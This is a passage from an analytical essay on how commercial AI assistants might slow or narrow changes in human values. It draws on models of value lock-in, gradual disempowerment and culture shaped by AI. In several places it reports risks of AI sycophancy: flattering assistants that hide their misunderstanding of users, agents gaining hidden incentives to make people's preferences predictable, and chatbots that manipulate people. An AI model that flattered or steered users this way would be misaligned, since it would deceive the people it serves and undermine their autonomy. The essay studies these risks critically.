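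MacAskill writes mostly about rulers. The table applies the same mechanisms to companies as well, which takes some guesswork.

| Mechanism | State with an ideology | Market with none |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution that AI enforces | The ruling party writes in its doctrine | Companies have no doctrine to write in, but gain if the constitution protects their business |
| Designed minds | The state demands loyal AI systems, and perhaps loyal children | Companies design assistants that customers like and keep paying for |
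| Self-modification | Officials make their own loyalty unshakeable | Customers buy changes to their wants, and some choose lasting contentment |
| Concentrated power | One party controls the army and the courts | A few companies supply most people's advice |
| Entrenchment that buys more | Each decade in power pays for better surveillance | Profits pay for lobbying and for buying up rivals |

Party leaders have an interest in keeping a doctrine that justifies their power. A company usually doesn't care what its customers value as long as they keep paying. If their interests switched from celebrity gossip to philosophy, it would sell them philosophy. It may still have an indirect interest in keeping their values stable, because predictable customers are cheaper to serve. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that AI agents could acquire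 a hidden incentive to make people's preferences more predictable. That could happen even if nobody at the company intended it.

A state can also imprison people, whereas the worst most companies can do is close an account. Commercial influence would therefore need a government's help to become permanent, and an American government might provide it by accident. MacAskill suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI institutions on liberal principles, the country's founders may have fixed some of their values for an extremely long time. Those institutions might also protect companies. The New Mexico judge who declined to restrict Meta's algorithms cited the First Amendment, and an AI court permanently bound to today's reading of it might protect engagement-driven feeds long after voters had turned against them. But the Constitution allows amendments,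 which an AI system that enforced it faithfully would have to accept.

A revolt, a reforming leader or a foreign rival can bring down an ideology. These can also end commercial influence, as can lawsuits, changes in fashion and better products. One company could avoid most of these threats by becoming so dominant that nobody could compete with it or regulate it. But its owners would then be rulers with opinions of their own, as Musk's changes to Grok suggest, and the danger would be much the same as with a state.

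Markets can lock in a technology without any ideology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauges, the distance between the rails. Once enough track and trains share a gauge, changing it becomes very expensive, even if another would be better. But politics also played a large part in standardizing gauges in Britain and the United States. Parliament settled the British dispute in 1846, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty in the United States.

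### How values could narrow without anyone intending it

The arguments so far assume that someone wants to keep power or protect a business. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over society even if nobody intends it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people will have less influence even if they can still vote and shop. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions out of caution would lose business to less cautious competitors.

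Kulveit and colleagues' argument bears most directly on reflection where it discusses culture, which they take to include beliefs, values and art. Ideas have always needed people to pass them on. A sect that forbids its members to have children must keep finding converts or die out, and a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. This dependence on people limits the damage harmful ideas can do, though only weakly, since many have lasted for centuries.

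AI systems can now write a song, choose who hears it and discuss it with the listener. If they can sustain an idea without people's help, the idea could survive no matter how much it harms people. AI can also produce and test new variants of an idea much faster than people learn to resist them. People took years to become wary of spam email, but a manipulative chatbot could change its approach every day.

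Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users shared their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and these texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models then proved easy to push into the same behaviour. Machines helped to spread this cultural pattern, but it did little harm. Developers now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent it, which is evidence that companies can stop such a pattern when it embarrasses them.

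Sharma and colleagues connect this theory to their study of Claude conversations, in which severe risks were rare. They suggest that people working with AI might outcompete people working alone, even when the work they produce with AI expresses values they don't hold. Important work could then move away from human values because the AI-assisted work was cheaper or better, without anyone being deceived.

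In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) extends the argument about culture to a process in which AI gradually takes over making, selecting, passing on and arguing about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer tell whether it does. Sahoo worries most about AI replacing the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they think. Workers notice when they lose their jobs, but people may never feel a loss if their culture's values drift, because they judge the culture by values they learned from it.

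This is a serious point, but it makes the theory hard to test, because people would seem equally content whether AI had captured their culture or was serving them well. Sahoo proposes several measures that could help, including the share of people's social time spent with other people. Someone who spends three hours a day with friends and one with a chatbot would score 0.75. A falling score would show that AI was replacing human company, though not that anyone's values had become worse. Sahoo tests none of this. Sahoo also states that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections, but the experiments on X and Facebook do not establish that.

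There is a little evidence of narrowing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the result, until a population settles on false beliefs. It reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models. These drops fit the hypothesis, but they could also occur because a new model attracts different users and gives existing ones new things to do. Nor does a drop in diversity show that people have come to agree on something false.

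### Assistants that hold people to their past preferences

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, describe a simpler way that AI could slow moral change. An assistant that learns what its user wants may keep encouraging those wants after the user has begun to outgrow them. Their mathematical model has six main quantities:

- *V*, the values that a person holds now;
- *M*, the assistant's picture of those values, which it learns from the past;
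- *E*, the values that would work best in the person's present circumstances;
- *α*, how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its picture of them;
- *λ*, how quickly the assistant updates that picture;
- *w*, how quickly the person learns from experience.

The full model also includes the influence of friends and some random exploration. Without those, each step works like this:

New *V* = *V* + *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

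New *M* = *M* + *λ*(*V* − *M*)

Suppose Marta has always put her career first. On a scale from 0 (career first) to 100 (family first), she and her assistant's picture of her are both at 0. Then her father falls ill, and the position that would suit her best moves to 100. With invented numbers of 0.2 for *w*, 0.3 for *α* and 0.1 for *λ*, her values change as follows.

| Step | Marta without an assistant | Marta with an assistant | The assistant's picture of her |
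|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | 49 | 36 | 5 |
| 10 | 89 | 52 | 26 |

At the second step, experience moves Marta up by 0.2 × 80 = 16 points. The assistant is still filling her calendar with conferences, which pulls her back by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, so she goes from 20 to 30. She reaches 90 after 11 steps without the assistant and after 54 steps with it.

She does get there in the end. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "value lock-in" for this slowdown, but they also prove that the effect of any single shock fades in their basic model. The model therefore supports a claim about delay rather than permanence. If circumstances keep changing at a steady speed, the person never catches up and stays behind by a fixed number of steps:

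Steps behind = (*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*)

The model's main result is that a stronger pull always increases the lag. With the default settings (0.1 for *α* and *λ*, and 0.05 for *w*), a person with an assistant is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 for a person without one. If the assistant updates its picture five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 steps.

Delay can also spread from people to institutions. If laws and customs follow public opinion and adjust as fast as individuals do, a society without assistants changes at half the speed of the outside forces acting on it, and one with the default assistants changes at a third of that speed.

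The model can produce a permanent effect if the developer also gives the assistant fixed values. Suppose Marta's assistant moves towards a developer's preference for careers, at 0, as strongly as it moves towards Marta. Marta then settles at 57, however long her father is ill. The effect is permanent only if the developer's preference never changes. A censorship rule that no official ever relaxed would be enough, and so would a sales target that a company never dropped. American developers publish values for their AI models, but they also revise those values.

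Nobody has fitted this model to real people, and its most important quantity, the strength of the assistant's pull over many years, is unknown. It also leaves out births and deaths, although young people are a major source of new values. The model assumes that people's values ought to change with their circumstances, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if a society were abandoning human rights, assistants that held people to their old values might protect those rights.

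One proposed remedy is an assistant that influences its user less when the user falls behind. But someone would have to decide which values the user should catch up with, and making that decision would give them considerable power.

Making assistants less personal might not help either. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points out that a model trained on average preferences imposes the majority's taste on everyone. If 60 per cent of raters prefer blunt answers, the 40 per cent who want caveats get blunt answers too. Gârbacea thinks that personal assistants respect autonomy better, and that developers can manage the risk of lock-in by limiting how far assistants adapt. That is plausible but untested. An average that hardly changes would also make people's preferences more alike, much as a developer's fixed values do.

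### Why commercial influence might fade

Tastes and companies change quickly, as the collapse of Character Technologies showed. A company that depends on attention also has good reason to look for the next fashion, so commercial AI might make values change faster. Users can leave, as many do when they tire of an app, and rivals can attract them with products that support reflection. An early example of such a product is the browser extension that re-ranks X's feed by its users' own values.

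Persuasion may also be weaker than people fear. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, judged that the effects of existing social media persuasion were "probably overblown". Barnes noted that only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and that studies of propaganda had found small effects. Barnes also argued that evolution should have left us few simple weaknesses, because people whom any stranger could easily manipulate would have done badly. The small shifts in opinion among people who switched to X's algorithmic feed fit Barnes's view fairly well.

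Jedlička objects that theories of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. The theories include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that might stop it, such as strikes, protests and new laws. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects several paths instead of one worldwide decline because countries differ. The European Union, for example, regulates AI more strictly than the United States does.

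These are good reasons to doubt that people would become permanently passive without resisting. But as Jedlička admits, the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Both groups were also defending their livelihoods, and people may not fight as hard against a product they enjoy.

### Who would still want to leave

Users who leave Character.AI for another companion app with the same incentives keep the same habit. People's values could therefore narrow even if no company lasted ten years. Whether that narrowing becomes permanent depends on whether people keep wanting something different, since those who don't want to leave won't use their freedom to do so.

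Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which people keep using an assistant because it agrees with them, even when both are out of touch. The chance that they use it depends on the distance *d* between their values and its picture of them, and on its sycophancy *s*, which runs from 0 to just under 1. With the default settings:

Chance of use = *e*^(−5(1 − *s*)*d*²)

At a distance of 0.4, people would use an honest assistant 45 per cent of the time. They would use a flattering one with *s* = 0.8 85 per cent of the time, because flattery hides how badly it understands them. Competition then works poorly, since few people switch to a better assistant when they see nothing wrong with the one they have.

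Reliance can also grow with use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) expresses Kulveit's argument as a mathematical model in which taking an AI's advice changes how much a person relies on it later. An assistant may also become a person's main source of news. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, if the assistant's picture of a person shapes half of what that person learns about the world, the lag grows from 40 steps to 90, and it grows without limit as that share approaches 100%. This is the model's other route to a permanent effect, and it could happen in a free market if people found it convenient to rely on the assistant.

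Barnes's doubts about social media did not extend to assistants and companions. Persuading someone takes a lot of a person's time, and Barnes thought an AI with unlimited time might influence someone about as much as a charismatic, opinionated spouse. Barnes gave a 30 per cent chance that companions would have roughly that power at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, and the same chance for assistants, but called the numbers "very made-up". In experiments since then, chatbots have shifted political opinions and sold sponsored books, but most of these experiments involved single conversations, and nobody has measured how using one assistant for years affects a person's values.

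Even people who manage to leave may not escape the influence. People who turn off X's algorithm still see posts from the accounts it led them to follow. Customers' power also depends on having money to spend. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of American spending, and most of them earn their money by working. If AI took over most of the work, companies would have less reason to care whether customers left. Governments that relied on taxes from AI profits would also have less reason to listen to voters, which would weaken the courts and legislatures that are supposed to correct the market.

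On present evidence, permanent influence threatens a minority more than whole populations. Adults in the phone experiment still wanted to cut down on their phone use, and the students could say they would prefer a campus without TikTok. Lock-in is unlikely as long as people like them can act on what they want. The argument for lock-in is stronger for children who grow up with an AI assistant, because they may never come to want anything different from what it offers.

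### What an American lead would change

Most of this could happen whichever country leads. The competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe also pushes Chinese companies to hand decisions to AI, and one of them, MiniMax, already sells AI companions abroad. Suppose, for illustration, that commercial AI had a 10 per cent chance of permanently narrowing people's values under an American lead and an 8 per cent chance under a Chinese one. The American lead would then add only 2 percentage points. The other 8 would be a reason to object to commercial AI in general, since preventing an American lead would not remove them.

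MacAskill thinks that if AI starts to improve very rapidly, even a small lead could become decisive, and the winner would probably take steps to protect its position. He expects that the winner's system of government might change greatly afterwards, but that whether the United States or China had won would still matter for the long-term future. A dominant American government could choose the fixed values in most of the world's AI assistants, as could a Chinese one. In the American case, whether those values included a commercial aim would depend on how much influence the companies had in Washington.

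A US lead could also affect whether other countries are free to choose differently. If Europe can require feeds that do not profile their users, and China can ban chatbots from trying to keep users who say goodbye from leaving, everyone can compare the results, and a mistake in one place need not spread everywhere. Anthropic and others want the United States to promote American AI abroad. That could make the commercial danger more lasting if Washington also used trade threats to stop other governments from regulating the products. The effect would be much weaker if those governments could buy American models and still set their own rules.

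The race to lead in AI may be more dangerous than a win by either country. Fear of losing gives governments a reason to delay rules that might slow their companies, and gives companies a reason to release whatever users like best. Both countries would face these pressures until the outcome was clear, and people would be forming their habits with AI during the same period.
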